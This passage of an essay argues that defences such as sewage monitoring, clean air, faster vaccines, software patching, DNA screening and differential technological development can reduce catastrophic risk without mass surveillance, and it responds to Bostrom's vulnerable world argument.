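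The app could protect privacy so well partly because it only gave advice. Officials could not use it to find someone who ignored a warning. A system for catching attackers would have to identify at least the people it flagged, and someone would have to decide what it should detect. Those targets could later be changed, just as a dog trained to find explosives can also learn to find cash.

Physicists have proposed something similar for nuclear disarmament. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is real before a country gets credit for dismantling it, but measuring the warhead could reveal its design. In a method that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014, the country secretly preloads each set of detectors with the reverse of the expected measurement. A real warhead then brings every detector to the same count, while a fake leaves a pattern. To keep the country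 from tailoring the detectors to a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object, including one that both sides accept as genuine. Researchers later tested the approach on metal cubes, but no treaty uses it.

### Why less damage means less surveillance

Governments can reduce the harm from an attack without finding the attacker. A simple formula shows why this matters:

expected harm = chance of an attack × chance of success × damage.

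Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone tries to start a pandemic, an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and a success kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 million, or 100,000 deaths a year. To reduce this to 1,000, the police would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts. The table shows how that percentage falls as better defences reduce the number of deaths from a successful attempt.

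| Deaths from a successful attack | Expected deaths a year without policing | Share of attempts the police must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 90% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | none |

These numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If each attack does a tenth of the damage, the police can miss ten times as many attempts for the same expected harm. They can also use a much shorter watch list, with far fewer innocent people on it, if they need to catch only half of all attackers.

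The formula gives an average, which can hide what people most fear. It gives the same result for a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 10 million people as for losing 100,000 every year, and it is a poor guide to disasters from which civilization could not recover. Good defences also reduce the other two quantities, because an attack that will probably fail is less attractive. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases a plan for American biosecurity on this idea. Unlike cameras that look for criminals, defences against disease also help with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they can repay their cost even if nobody ever attacks.

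### Sewage, clean air and vaccines

An outbreak that doubles every four days grows eightfold in 12 days, so detecting it 12 days earlier means dealing with an eighth as many infections. Testing sewage can give health officials early warning. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus at a London sewage works that serves about 4 million people. The government offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, although doctors had found no one paralysed by the disease. Because the samples mixed waste from so many homes, officials could learn almost nothing from them about any one person.

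Officials still have to either know what to look for or sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for anything unusual. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* set out a new approach to this kind of monitoring in July 2026.

Masks and clean air work even against a virus that nobody has identified. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an epidemic shrinks once protective measures prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections. For R = 3, that is two-thirds. Suppose good masks prevent 40 per cent of infections and better air filters prevent 50 per cent of those that remain. Together they prevent 70 per cent, and the epidemic dies out. For a disease as contagious as measles, where R may be 15, they would have to prevent 93 per cent. People also have to wear the masks, and a government that forced them to would restrict their liberty, though far less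 than constant video surveillance would.

Vaccines take longer. Getting from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine took 326 days for covid-19, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. In 2024, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues used a model to estimate that meeting that goal for covid-19 would have saved about 8.3 million more lives, though the figure is sensitive to how quickly factories could have made the doses.

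The American biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall supports DNA screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to 王. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats.

### Repairing software before an attack

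Software developers can protect millions of computers with one repair, but only if people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. Those trusts could have protected themselves by keeping their computers up to date, without anyone having to identify the attackers.

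AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, which is one reason to give security specialists access to a model like Mythos before the public can freely use the same abilities. Developers then have a chance to fix the worst flaws first. This helps least with old factory and hospital equipment, which owners may be unable to update without shutting it down.

Some attacks are very hard to defend against. Bostrom thinks there may never be an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. If so, the world would have to keep relying on the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium.

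### Can protection arrive before the danger?

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technique becomes available in 2035 and a defence against it in 2038. If the risk of disaster in between is 5 per cent a year, the total risk over the three years is about 14 per cent. Delaying the technique by one year and speeding up the defence by two would remove the gap.

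Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes. The strategy could help even if every possible technology will eventually be developed.

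Protective research is often hard to tell from dangerous research. In 2011 two scientific teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The teams hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses should alarm health officials, but critics feared their work would show others how to start a pandemic. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold the details, then changed its mind in 2012 after the teams revised their papers.

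The British scholar David Collingridge described another difficulty in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, so changing it is harder.

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that researchers can find the dangers in advance. He responds to Bostrom's doubts about giving up technologies in general by arguing that experts could recognise risky branches of research without predicting every invention. He compares them to a good mechanic, who knows roughly what each group of parts in a car does and which ones tend to fail, though a driver may find the thousands of parts baffling. He answers the objection that this is too complex by listing things that experts wrongly called impossible, such as flying from New York to Paris.

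Those mistakes show that sceptics can be wrong, but they do not show that anyone can draw the map, and Ćirković partly concedes this. A mechanic also works on a machine that somebody designed and that has broken down many times before. Nobody has that experience with technologies that do not exist. A detailed map of the dangers might also help an attacker, so its makers would have to decide who could see it. A rougher map could still help a funding agency, for example, consider what misuse a project might make easier before funding it.

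Speeding up protective technologies is politically easier than slowing down dangerous ones. A government can pay for air filters without anyone's permission. But if it closes a dangerous research programme, scientists elsewhere may continue the work, and companies will resist losing a profitable product.

### Is partial protection enough?

Bostrom supports many of these measures but argues that they protect against only some technologies. DNA screening, for example, does nothing about dangers that don't involve DNA. He therefore turns to preventive policing for a general solution.

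One reply is that no existing technology matches Bostrom's worst case. He writes that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. Today's worst weapons require scarce materials and skills, so governments can guard those instead of watching the whole population. It would be strange to accept constant surveillance now because of an invention nobody has made, when better screening and cleaner air would help with dangers that already exist.

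The reply is weaker as a prediction, because Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and AI may soon make scientific discovery much faster.

But some measures are broader than others. A list of dangerous sequences covers only the threats people thought to include, while clean indoor air protects against most airborne germs, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Governments can therefore prepare for many biological dangers without knowing what they are. They have no comparable defense against a weapon like the kitchen-table bomb Bostrom imagined.

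### Which measures need every country to take part?

DNA screening is partly limited by the least careful suppliers, because a customer whom American suppliers refuse might buy from one abroad. But American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell there. China has no national screening rule, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

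That still leaves about half the world's orders. Zakaria and colleagues warn that very demanding standards might lead suppliers in poorer countries to give up on screening. They suggest starting with basic checks and free or subsidised tools, then raising the standard over time. Their advice is sensible, though the group includes staff of SecureDNA and of another organisation that offers a screening tool.

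Graded access to AI is more fragile because a single company that releases a dangerous open-weight model makes it available to the whole world at once, whereas a careless DNA supplier has to make and ship each order. Cryptographic verification also depends on cooperation. It can make an agreement more acceptable to a suspicious government, but it can't reveal much about a government that refuses to take part.

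Defence is the approach that depends least on every country agreeing. A country that filters its air, stores good masks and repairs its software is safer whatever its neighbours do, and it also passes on fewer infections. Inventing a vaccine is nearly the opposite of a weakest-link problem, because the most successful participant determines the result for everyone. Hirshleifer, who gave the example of the island's sea wall, called such tasks "best shot". One laboratory's vaccine can protect people in every country, including those that contributed nothing.

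Someone still has to make enough doses and share them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A virus has more chances to mutate into a form that vaccines no longer stop when countries are left without them, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for doses and outbreak monitoring elsewhere. They can do this without a world government or surveillance of private conversations.
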